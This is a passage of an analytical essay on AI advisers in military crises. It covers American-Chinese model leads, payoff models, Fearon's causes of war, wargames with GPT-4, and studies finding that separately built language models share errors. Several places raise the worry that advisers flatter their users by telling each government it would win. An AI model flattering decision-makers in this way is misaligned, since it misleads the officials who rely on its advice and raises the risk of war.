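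Because distillation reduces the need for huge computing resources, Elbaum thinks that American controls on chip exports can't preserve the lead by themselves. He proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons in AI companies, get exclusive access to breakthrough models for a time before their public release, and refine them with fresh data from the field. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying a new model runs from its public release, when a rival can also start imitating it. If the lag is four months, a Pentagon that met the deadline would have about three months before a comparable open model appeared.

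If American models keep improving and rivals stay four months behind, the Pentagon can always have the better model. The value of that lead depends on how much four months of progress improves an adviser's advice, which nobody appears to have measured. Elbaum agrees that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient, because a military must also integrate, test and deploy them.

### What Chinese military writing reveals about integration

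Chinese military writers also regard integration as the hard part. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals linked to the Chinese military, along with officers' statements and press reports. Most of this writing concerns weapons, drones and the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Some of it covers research on advisory systems, including ones that help commanders plan fires, assign forces and coordinate missions across land, sea and air.

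The Chinese authors complain about a shortage of real-world data, especially on underwater operations and complex air combat. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its military has nothing like the American record of recent operations. The authors suggest collecting more data from varied operations, generating artificial data and using methods that need less data. These steps could narrow the gap, but artificial data are only as realistic as the assumptions behind them.

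An instructor at an army command college in Nanjing argues that officers must learn to ask suitable questions and recognise the limits of AI, because a model can't take responsibility for the consequences. Chinese military writers use the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument suggests that such officers would gain little from better predictions. But Wang and colleagues think that China may try to use advanced AI to make up for its commanders' weaknesses. An adviser that did this well could help a weak staff more than a strong one, in which case giving both sides equally good tools would narrow the gap between them.

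Wang and colleagues found several reports of local units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, with no concrete applications or published results. This is weak evidence that China is behind, and even weaker evidence that it has caught up. Journal articles may not reflect what units do, a military may prefer to keep its best systems secret, and the review ends in July 2025, more than a year ago.

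### When neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study from January 2026, examines wars in which neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The study concludes that the US military should use AI in ways that rely on mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience. Some of these would require large changes in how it normally operates.

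ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes how the study calculates the value of numbers using Lanchester's square law. Under this formula from the First World War era, a force's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. In the example, 300 advanced autonomous jets face 950 cheap drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. AI helps a strategy of numbers because aircraft without pilots are cheaper and a commander can accept losing them. Wang and colleagues point out that China may already have an advantage here, since it leads the world in producing cheap drones.

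The findings on hiding and command are more relevant to AI advice. Burdette and his colleagues expect armies to use AI to confuse the enemy as well as to find it, with decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture can be so hard mathematically that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. Even a superintelligent adviser couldn't analyse information it didn't have. For much the same reason, the researchers expect commanders to keep leaving many decisions to local units, which know things headquarters doesn't.

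In cyberspace, AI could favour defenders by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, though the AI systems themselves would give attackers a new target. In all four contests, one side can still win even when both have similar technology. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the advantage may go to whichever side best manages the organisational transition, which may not be the United States. This gives some support to the claim that a lead lasts. But deception limits how much any adviser can add. The study's most striking numbers also concern drones, and those findings may not apply to a crisis in which nobody has fired yet.

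### How long each part of an advantage lasts

The lead from better models fades fastest, within months if the estimates of the lag are right. A lead from a new use of a model may last somewhat longer. Grossman and Goldman write that in 2024 Ukraine put software on its drones that locked onto the image of a target, so they could complete an attack when Russian jamming cut the link to the operator. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Ukraine's lead lasted about a year, and Russia overcame it with a different technology rather than by copying Ukraine's software.

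Trained people and usable data take years to build up. According to The Decoder, the Navy's strategy aims to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal year 2029, three years after the strategy began. China opened a university for its military information force in June 2025, and the technical officers who study there will need time to reach staffs where they can have any influence. A state that starts this work late can't finish it in four months by downloading a better model. The advantage from records of past operations may last longest, since a rival can't go back and collect them, though the records lose value as weapons and opponents change.

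The claim that American officers would use equal tools better is plausible, but it is mostly an inference from how earlier technologies spread. The Decoder also reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. That doesn't show whether the plans improved, or whether a Chinese staff with a similar tool would have saved less time. A fair test would give staffs from different countries the same adviser and the same crisis, and compare their decisions with and without it, but no such result appears to be public.

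### How large a lead would have to be

In the payoff model from the previous section, A does better than under mutual restraint only if it prevails more than 56% of the time, since mutual restraint gives it 47 and the expected disaster loss is 9. Suppose A's adviser multiplies A's effectiveness by 1.5 and B's adviser multiplies B's by 1.3. A then prevails with probability 1.5/2.8, or 53.6%, and gets 44.6 after the disaster loss. That is more than the 41 it gets when the advisers are equally good, but less than the 47 from mutual restraint.

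| B's multiplier (A's is 1.5) | A prevails | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 1.4 | 51.7% | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| 1.3 | 53.6% | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| 1.2 | 55.6% | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| 1.1 | 57.7% | 48.7 | 33.3 |

A passes 56% only if B's multiplier is below about 1.18, which means B gets little more than a third of the improvement that A gets. A rival that benefits so little would do better not to adopt. With these numbers, B gets 35.5 without an adviser while A has one, and it needs a multiplier of about 1.2 to do better by adopting. A would therefore gain more from its lead than from mutual restraint only against a rival that had no good reason to adopt. Different numbers would move these thresholds, but the argument for a lasting lead still looks strongest against a state that can't make much use of AI advisers, and weaker against a competent rival that is somewhat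 behind.

The same arithmetic applies when one state's models permanently lag the other's. If four months of progress raises the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.5, a state that is always four months ahead prevails 51.7% of the time. To prevail more than 56% of the time through the lag alone, it would need four months of progress to make its staff about 27% more effective, which seems like a large gain to expect from a software update.

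The model's result depends heavily on the assumed risk of disaster. With multipliers of 1.5 and 1.3, A prefers joint adoption to mutual restraint if the chance of disaster when both adopt is below about 2.2%. The model assumes 3%. Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment in effect assumes that this chance is low. If he is right, even a modest lead could justify refusing a reciprocal limit.

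### Which limits would cost a lead

If skill comes from practice, a ban on AI advice would set the leading state back by more than the months it lasted. Officers would stop learning when to trust an adviser, and engineers would stop getting corrections from its users. A one-sided ban would be worse, as the complaint about "unilateral disarmament" implies. In the model, with B's multiplier at 1.3, A's payoff would fall from 44.6 to 39.0 if A gave up its adviser. Even a reciprocal ban could look unfair to the leader, since it would lose years of organisational work, more than its rival would.

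A rule that officials must test each new model on realistic crises before relying on it would shorten the Pentagon's three-month head start in models, but unlike other limits, it could well strengthen the part of the lead that lasts for years. Evaluation is one way for a staff to learn where an adviser fails, and that knowledge is part of the skill that rivals supposedly can't copy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI without matching growth in evaluation, staff or legal capacity. It adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeats the one-month deadline for new models but doesn't direct any funding to making sure they are reliable.

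## The case that better advice helps both sides

Good advice can benefit both rivals if it keeps them out of a war that neither wants. For example, an AI adviser that correctly identifies a rival's troop movement as a harmless exercise spares both countries a dangerous response.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber gives an optimistic version of this view. He imagines governments consulting AI advisers that reason well and whose reasoning both they and other governments can trust. Access to such advice, he writes, "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game". His main example is an agreement to prevent runaway AI development, not a military crisis. He also has doubts, including that advisers may flatter their users and that it may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise.

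### Why states fight costly wars

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle. War costs both sides lives and money, so both would be better off if they agreed in advance on the outcome that fighting would produce and skipped the fighting. It isn't enough to explain why states quarrel. A theory of war between rational states also has to explain why they miss a deal that both would prefer, and Fearon considers three possible reasons:

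- Each government has private information about its forces and its willingness to fight, and has reasons to bluff about it or hide it.
- A deal exists, but one side would later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.
- The thing in dispute is indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy.

He illustrates the effect of disagreement about strength with two states that must divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the full $100. A state that expects to win with probability p values war at 100p − 20 dollars and will refuse any smaller share. If both know the odds are even, each values war at $30, and any split that gives both sides more than that is better than fighting. If each is certain it would win, both demand at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. The table adds cases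 in between.

| A's estimate of its own chances | B's estimate of its own chances | A's minimum | B's minimum | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $80 | $80 | $160 | No |
| 75% | 75% | $55 | $55 | $110 | No |
| 75% | 50% | $55 | $30 | $85 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | $40 | $40 | $80 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | $30 | $30 | $60 | Yes |

A deal is possible as long as the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%, because the $40 that a war would waste leaves room for some overconfidence. Advisers only have to bring the total below that threshold, and one accurate adviser may be enough. If both states put their chances at 75%, they fight, and since the true odds are even, each can expect only $30. If B's adviser then corrects B's estimate to 50%, the two can settle, with A getting between $55 and $70 and B getting the rest. Both do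 better than they would have in a war, although A gets the larger share because its staff still overestimates its chances.

The threshold depends on how much war costs. If fighting cost each side only $5, a deal would be ruled out even if each put its chance of winning at just 60%. If war cost more than the prize was worth, as a nuclear war presumably would, even certain victory wouldn't be worth fighting for, so overconfidence about winning couldn't rule out a deal. Between nuclear powers, the danger probably comes more from limited fighting that both expect to control, or from misjudging how much the rival is willing to risk.

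### Which causes of war advice could ease

Fearon describes three ways two governments can reach conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias them, the problem may be too complex for their analysts, or each may know something the other doesn't. Only the last fits a strict definition of rationality, but AI advisers seem most likely to help with the other two.

Fearon suspects that complexity may cause more disagreement about military strength than secrets do. If secrets mattered most, rational leaders would become less confident whenever a rival refused to back down, because its refusal would suggest that it knew something they didn't. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis. An AI adviser could remind them each time that a rival's refusal may reflect information they lack.

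Game theorists disagree about whether overconfidence on both sides can cause war between fully rational states. Fey and Ramsay built a class of models in which it can't, while Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend the older view that it can. The dispute matters less for AI advisers than it might seem, because real staffs make mistakes that a fully rational state wouldn't, and an adviser could correct those mistakes most easily.

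Better analysis helps less when the other side is keeping secrets. Fearon writes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It couldn't just announce the improvement, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder. Better analysis in St Petersburg might have reduced Russian confidence somewhat, but Japan was hiding much of the evidence that mattered.

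A state's willingness to fight is even harder to judge from outside. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. In Fearon's model, if a state loses nothing by making a threat, a rational rival makes the same demand whatever it hears. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more believable, but they also bring war closer. An AI adviser might read such signals more accurately than a tired staff would, but it couldn't tell a sincere warning from a bluff if both used the same words.

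*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* applies Fearon's account to AI forecasting and cites reconnaissance satellites as an existing technology that reduces private information. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a satellite collects new evidence about the rival's forces, while an adviser mostly interprets evidence its government already has.

Better advice does little about commitment problems, because they can cause war even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. In the $100 example, suppose whichever state attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55 to each state, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Two accurate advisers would report these same odds, and both states would still have an incentive to attack first. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause war by itself, but it shrinks the range of deals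 that both sides can trust.

He thinks that preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger, has been more common. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a wider war partly because they feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could have held it to that promise. In such a case, an accurate forecast could make war more likely by alerting a government to a decline it had overlooked.

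Some writers expect AI itself to create this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first state to develop superintelligence could break any earlier promise without fear of punishment, which would give its rivals a reason to attack beforehand. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea of such strikes as an example of the hype about military AI. An ordinary AI adviser gives its owner far less power than superintelligence would, so it's much less likely to provoke a preventive war by itself.

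Fearon thinks truly indivisible issues are rare, since states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Advisers could help a little by suggesting trades that diplomats had missed, but the obstacle is often political. Fearon notes that the two rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have taken turns as king, but no government could have won support for that arrangement at home.

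### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on how a rival's AI affects officials in a nuclear crisis. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played two tabletop games. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. The researchers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

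The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups got the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its national security institutions, while the other knew only that Purple had such AI. The players didn't know that Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round.

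In the first round, before anyone had fired, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six levels of severity for each of four kinds of pressure (diplomatic, informational, military and economic). The two groups didn't differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in average severity. But players who knew Purple's capability chose the mildest responses more often, ten times against four, because they expected Purple's AI to notice weak signals. The other group preferred mid-level moves that would test Purple's capabilities and resolve. These moves made up 60% of its choices, against 36% in the group that knew.

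Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green military advisers among others. In the third round, it struck military targets across both countries, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In these later rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

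The targeting choices didn't differ significantly either, though the groups gave different reasons for them. Players who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards targeting data processing and decision-making, partly to slow Purple down and give humans more time to respond. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who didn't know leaned towards weapons, because destroying them would help however Purple made its decisions. Some of them also thought Green might be safer if Purple was well advised, and worried that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its algorithms of new information and make their advice worse.

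The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in both later rounds. They differed significantly only in their military responses in the third round, when players who didn't know Purple's capability hit harder with conventional weapons. The others chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the games are weak evidence for that. With only 29 players, the games could reliably detect only large differences, so a non-significant result doesn't show that AI had no effect. The one significant result could also be chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, six comparisons would produce at least one about a quarter of the time.

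More seriously, the games can't show whether AI advice would have improved the players' decisions, because the players were reacting to a rival's AI rather than relying on their own. No comparison group faced a rival without AI. The script also made Purple escalate whatever Green did, so no decision could have prevented the war. At most, the games suggest that experienced officials don't become more aggressive early in a crisis just because they are unsure about a rival's AI, but that this uncertainty may matter once fighting starts.

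CSIS also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the games. Wars are rare and routine moves, such as sending more surveillance aircraft, are common, so an algorithm trained on past data should seldom mistake such a move for the start of a war. This seems right for a statistical warning system, though the same tendency could make it miss a real attack. The argument applies less clearly to a language model, because its training text probably covers wars far more than quiet weeks.

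### An AI council in a Taiwan crisis

In December 2023, an exercise at George Mason University tested a language model's choices more directly by letting it play the American side (Jaffer and Jones, 2024, *Artificial Instinct*). The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stop other ships from reaching it. One human team played senior officials of the National Security Council, which coordinates American security policy. GPT-4, without any special training, played the same officials in a parallel game. Another human team played China in both games.

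GPT-4's council was more defensive. It emphasised high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation, while the human council threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 also proposed measures that the humans hadn't considered, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The humans said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them. But GPT-4 left some questions unanswered, which would be a serious fault in a real crisis.

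The China team backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think the AI council's evidently non-confrontational approach may have encouraged the attack. Defensive advice isn't necessarily better, and if only one state follows it, that may encourage its rival to push further.

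One game isn't enough to support that conclusion. The China players were Americans who weren't fully separated from the human council's discussions, and the organisers had no proper control group. China also had no AI adviser, so the exercise couldn't show what happens when both sides get cautious advice. Its most useful finding for the case that advice helps both sides is probably a modest one, that GPT-4 could widen the range of options a council considered.

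### Groupthink and slower decisions

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) looked more closely at how officials might use such options. They asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences. The experts first wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

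AI advice could slow decisions down, because it would give officials more material to check and they might have to work out whether the rival had used AI to fake a video or shape its own moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh see a danger that a slower government would lose the initiative, but also a benefit if the extra time led to better decisions. An adviser could challenge shared assumptions, argue against the favoured plan and stop officials from fixing on the first option they heard.

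An AI adviser could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared having one to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. The agency that builds the adviser may gain influence too. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to have the best systems, which in the United States could give the Defense Department more influence in a crisis.

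Officials can still misread a rival even with more information. The experts found it hard to interpret Chinese moves when they didn't know whether a human or a machine had chosen them. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials would treat an aggressive move by a rival's AI as deliberate when it might be a malfunction. They conclude that officials' training and experience with the system could determine whether its effects are good or bad. Their findings come from expert discussion rather than a controlled comparison, so they identify possible effects but don't show how common those would be.

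### Secrets, opportunities and leaders who don't listen

Critics of this view can reply that each side will keep its secrets. Two advisers that see different secret files could both reason correctly and still encourage their governments to fight. A state that knows its rival uses an AI adviser may also design its bluffs to fool that adviser. The advisers also give governments something new to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can locate a data centre but can't reveal what its computers are running.

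Governments could choose to share some of this information. Players in the CSIS games who didn't know Purple's AI capability wanted both sides to understand each other's systems, because they thought this would make the crisis more stable. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests talks and possible agreements on human involvement in early warning. But openness can backfire if a government learns its rival's AI is better than it had feared.

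Better analysis can also reveal chances to attack. CSIS itself expects states that process more information to find more "windows of opportunity". Learning that one side is stronger doesn't have to cause a war. In the $100 example, if both advisers report that A would win 80% of the time, A demands at least $60 and B will accept anything above zero, so they can still settle. The danger is greater when an advantage depends on surprise. If A's adviser finds a gap in B's air defences, A can't mention it in negotiations without prompting B to close it. A has to attack while the gap is open or lose the advantage, and a more accurate adviser would find more such gaps.

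Leaders may also ignore calming advice. In July 1914 Germany's ambassador in London reported that Britain might join a war on the side of France and Russia. The German chancellor thought the British might be bluffing in response to what they took for a German bluff. In other cases a leader may want a war because he enjoys its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon sets such wars aside in his article, but he thinks they matter in practice. A better estimate of the country's losses won't do much to restrain a leader who doesn't expect to bear them. Such a leader might also prefer an adviser that agrees with him, which is one reason Goldhaber's worry about flattery is serious.

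### When joint adoption beats mutual restraint

In the payoff model, joint adoption beats mutual restraint by 48.5 to 47 if it cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The two states' gains in the contest still cancel out, but the lower risk leaves both better off.

There would be no dilemma either. If a single adviser cut the chance of disaster to 0.75%, a state that adopted alone would get 57.75 and its rival 37.75. Each state would adopt an adviser regardless of what the other did, as in the original example, but the result would now be good for both.

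However, the possible benefit is smaller than the possible harm. Halving the risk adds 1.5 to each payoff, while tripling it to 3%, as in the original example, subtracts 6. A government unsure which effect to expect would need to be at least 80% confident in the good one before it preferred joint adoption to mutual restraint. The threshold is the same in a more dangerous crisis, as long as good advisers still halve the risk and bad ones still triple it. Neither the two exercises nor the Carnegie workshop justifies that much confidence, since none of them compared cases where both sides had advisers with cases where neither did.

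If AI advice reduces the risk, it does so mainly by improving judgement rather than speed. A required delay would therefore sacrifice little of that benefit, and it would give officials time to ask the questions that the Carnegie experts wanted answered. But a ban on AI advice about nuclear warning would remove a possible check on false alarms where they are most dangerous.

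## Whether rival advisers share the same errors

An AI adviser can catch a false alarm only if it doesn't make the mistake that caused the alarm. If two rival governments have separate advisers that tend to be wrong about the same things at the same time, both governments could become alarmed together. Advisers that make different errors might offer some protection, since one government could stay calm while the other panicked.

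### Why separately built models may err alike

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests several reasons why language models built by different companies share errors. Developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so their models learn the same accounts of events and the same impressions of how often things happen. For instance, if historians write more about military exercises that hid an invasion than about those that didn't, any model trained on their work might overestimate the danger of an exercise. Developers also tune their models similarly, towards answers that people rate as helpful. And the major models all use the same basic design, the transformer. Spiro didn't test how much each of these causes contributes.

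Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may add to the problem because the new model can pick up the original's mistakes along with its skills. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* mentions claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied ChatGPT in this way. If those claims are true, an American and a Chinese adviser could share errors even if their developers had otherwise used completely different text.

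### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They compared each pair of models only on the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right.

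One leaderboard, Helm, had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, had 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. There, two models that were both wrong picked the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

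Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which people would choose too. But that doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed much more than others. A Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. On Helm, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was about 13.5 percentage points higher. Sharing a developer added only about two points. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy was smaller, at about five points, and sharing a developer added nearly seven. Kim and colleagues note that another team, using a different measure of similarity,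 also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If two rival states keep upgrading their advisers, the advisers may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

Using one model to check another doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders overrated those weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A government that asks a second language model to review its adviser's warnings could miss errors for the same reason.

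Leaderboard questions have known answers, but an adviser often has to judge what will happen next. Spiro tested this kind of judgement with 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event, and measured the error as the gap between that probability and the outcome. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors always rise and fall together. The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The events had already happened, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the average was still 0.78 after the 154 most suspicious questions were dropped.

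These models are now several generations old, and all three come from American companies. The 0.77 correlation probably also overstates how much the models share faults of their own. Two forecasters who independently answered about 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Part of the correlation therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be directly comparable.

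*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared errors within and across families of models. It used small versions of Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 from China. Each model had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families.

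The lower figure is probably more relevant to two rival states, unless both have installed the same open-weight model. But it comes from small models answering trick questions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation, since all the models were trained on the same myths.

They also tested whether tuning causes shared errors, by comparing models before and after developers trained them on people's preferences. The correlation between repeated runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. This is good evidence that tuning makes a model's own answers more uniform. But because each comparison involved only one model, it doesn't show that models tuned by different companies become more like each other.

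### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Shared errors matter only if officials believe them. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on Metaculus were adopting language models' answers, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than he would expect from people learning about events as they unfolded.

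That result is weak because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size measured. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Tired staff in a crisis, with minutes to decide and no record of their own past forecasts, might defer more.

Spiro also compared human and model errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus tended to overestimate how likely events were in much the same fields as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to prove much, but the obvious explanation is that the models learned this tendency from human writing. If so, analysts in rival states may have shared some of the same errors long before they had AI advisers.

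### When both sides get a false warning

Suppose that in each crisis, each state's adviser has a 5% chance of wrongly warning that the rival is about to attack. If the errors are independent, the chance that both give a false warning is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In general, if each adviser errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is r, both err with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

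If each adviser is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.77, the chance that both are wrong is about 3.9%, more than 15 times as high as if their errors were independent. The chance that at least one is wrong falls from 9.75% to about 6.1%.

| Correlation | Both warn falsely | Only one warns falsely | At least one warns falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
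| 0.20 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.40 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| 0.77 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The correlations of 0.77, from Spiro's forecasting questions, and 0.40, from Begin and colleagues, are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between false warnings in a crisis.

Correlation makes false warnings more likely to reach both sides at once, but it doesn't change the total number. When only one side is alarmed, the other may notice that its rival is behaving strangely, hold back its own forces and try to explain itself. When both are alarmed, each sees the other's preparations as proof that its own adviser was right, and neither is calm enough to stop the escalation. But correlation also makes one-sided alarms much rarer, which matters because a single frightened government can start a war by itself.

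Each extra double alarm replaces two single ones, so correlated errors raise the risk of war only if a double alarm is more than twice as likely to lead to war as a single one. Suppose a single alarm leads to war 1% of the time and a double alarm 10% of the time. The chance of war in a crisis then rises from 0.12% with independent errors to 0.41% at a correlation of 0.77. If a double alarm leads to war only 1.5% of the time, the same increase in correlation lowers the chance from 0.10% to 0.08%.

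The finding that more accurate models make more similar errors is not a reason to prefer less accurate advisers, because greater accuracy could still make simultaneous false warnings rarer. If the correlation between two advisers' errors rose from 0.40 to 0.77 as models improved, both would still give false warnings at the same time less often, as long as each adviser's false-warning rate fell from 5% to below about 2.8%.

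The common costs in the payoff model don't depend on correlated errors either, though correlation could make them a good deal larger. Suppose false warnings cause all of the risk that advisers add, and a false warning from one adviser alone leads to disaster 10% of the time. One adviser then raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 1.5%, as the model assumes. Two advisers with independent errors could add at most 1.2 percentage points, even if disaster followed every time both gave false warnings at once. At that maximum, the chance of disaster would be 2.2% and each state would get 43.4, still less than the 47 it gets from mutual restraint. The chance could reach the model's 3% only if the errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.77, about 46% of double false warnings would have to end in disaster for that to happen.

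### From quiz questions to a crisis

In these studies, all the models answered the same questions with the same information. Rival advisers would have different information, because each would read its own country's intercepts and satellite images. If one side's adviser gives a false warning because a sensor failed or an informant lied, that fault would not lead the other side's adviser to make the same mistake. Errors are more likely to coincide when they come from how the models interpret evidence, or from news reports that both read.

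Giving advisers different instructions can also make their errors less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation of their errors dropped from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Two governments would surely give their advisers different instructions, even if neither was trying to reduce the correlation.

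Rivals also ask different questions, because each side wants to know whether the other is about to attack. An American and a Chinese model might make the same mistake about China's intentions, but it could mislead only the Americans, since Chinese leaders already know what they intend. The correlation between models' errors on identical questions is therefore a poor guide to how often both sides would get a false warning.

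A general tendency to exaggerate danger would carry over much better, because it affects both questions. Spiro found something similar in all three models, which overestimated the likelihood of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The overestimate was about 7 points for geopolitics and about 25 for technology. Unlike correlation, a shared bias towards alarm raises both the chance that both advisers give a false warning and the chance that at least one does. If such a bias doubled each adviser's rate of false warnings from 5% to 10%, and the errors were otherwise independent, the first chance would rise from 0.25% to 1% and the second from 9.75% to 19%.

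Some shared errors would even make peace easier. In Fearon's $100 example, the two states can still settle if both advisers overestimate A's chances by the same amount, though B gets a worse deal than it should. Shared errors are dangerous when both advisers flatter their users, because they then tell each government that it would probably win, and those answers can't both be right.

### American and Chinese models in foreign policy tests

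*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions closer to an adviser's work. It used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and inserted the names of real countries to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did two American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama. CSIS later added DeepSeek-V3, whose recommendations resembled those of the more hawkish group.

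Both Chinese models were therefore on the hawkish side, but the results don't divide neatly by country. When given three possible responses, the small Llama model chose to use force about 26 percentage points more often than a larger Llama from the same company. The models didn't differ significantly on intervention, cooperation or alliances, so their advice varied most on escalation, where shared errors would be most dangerous.

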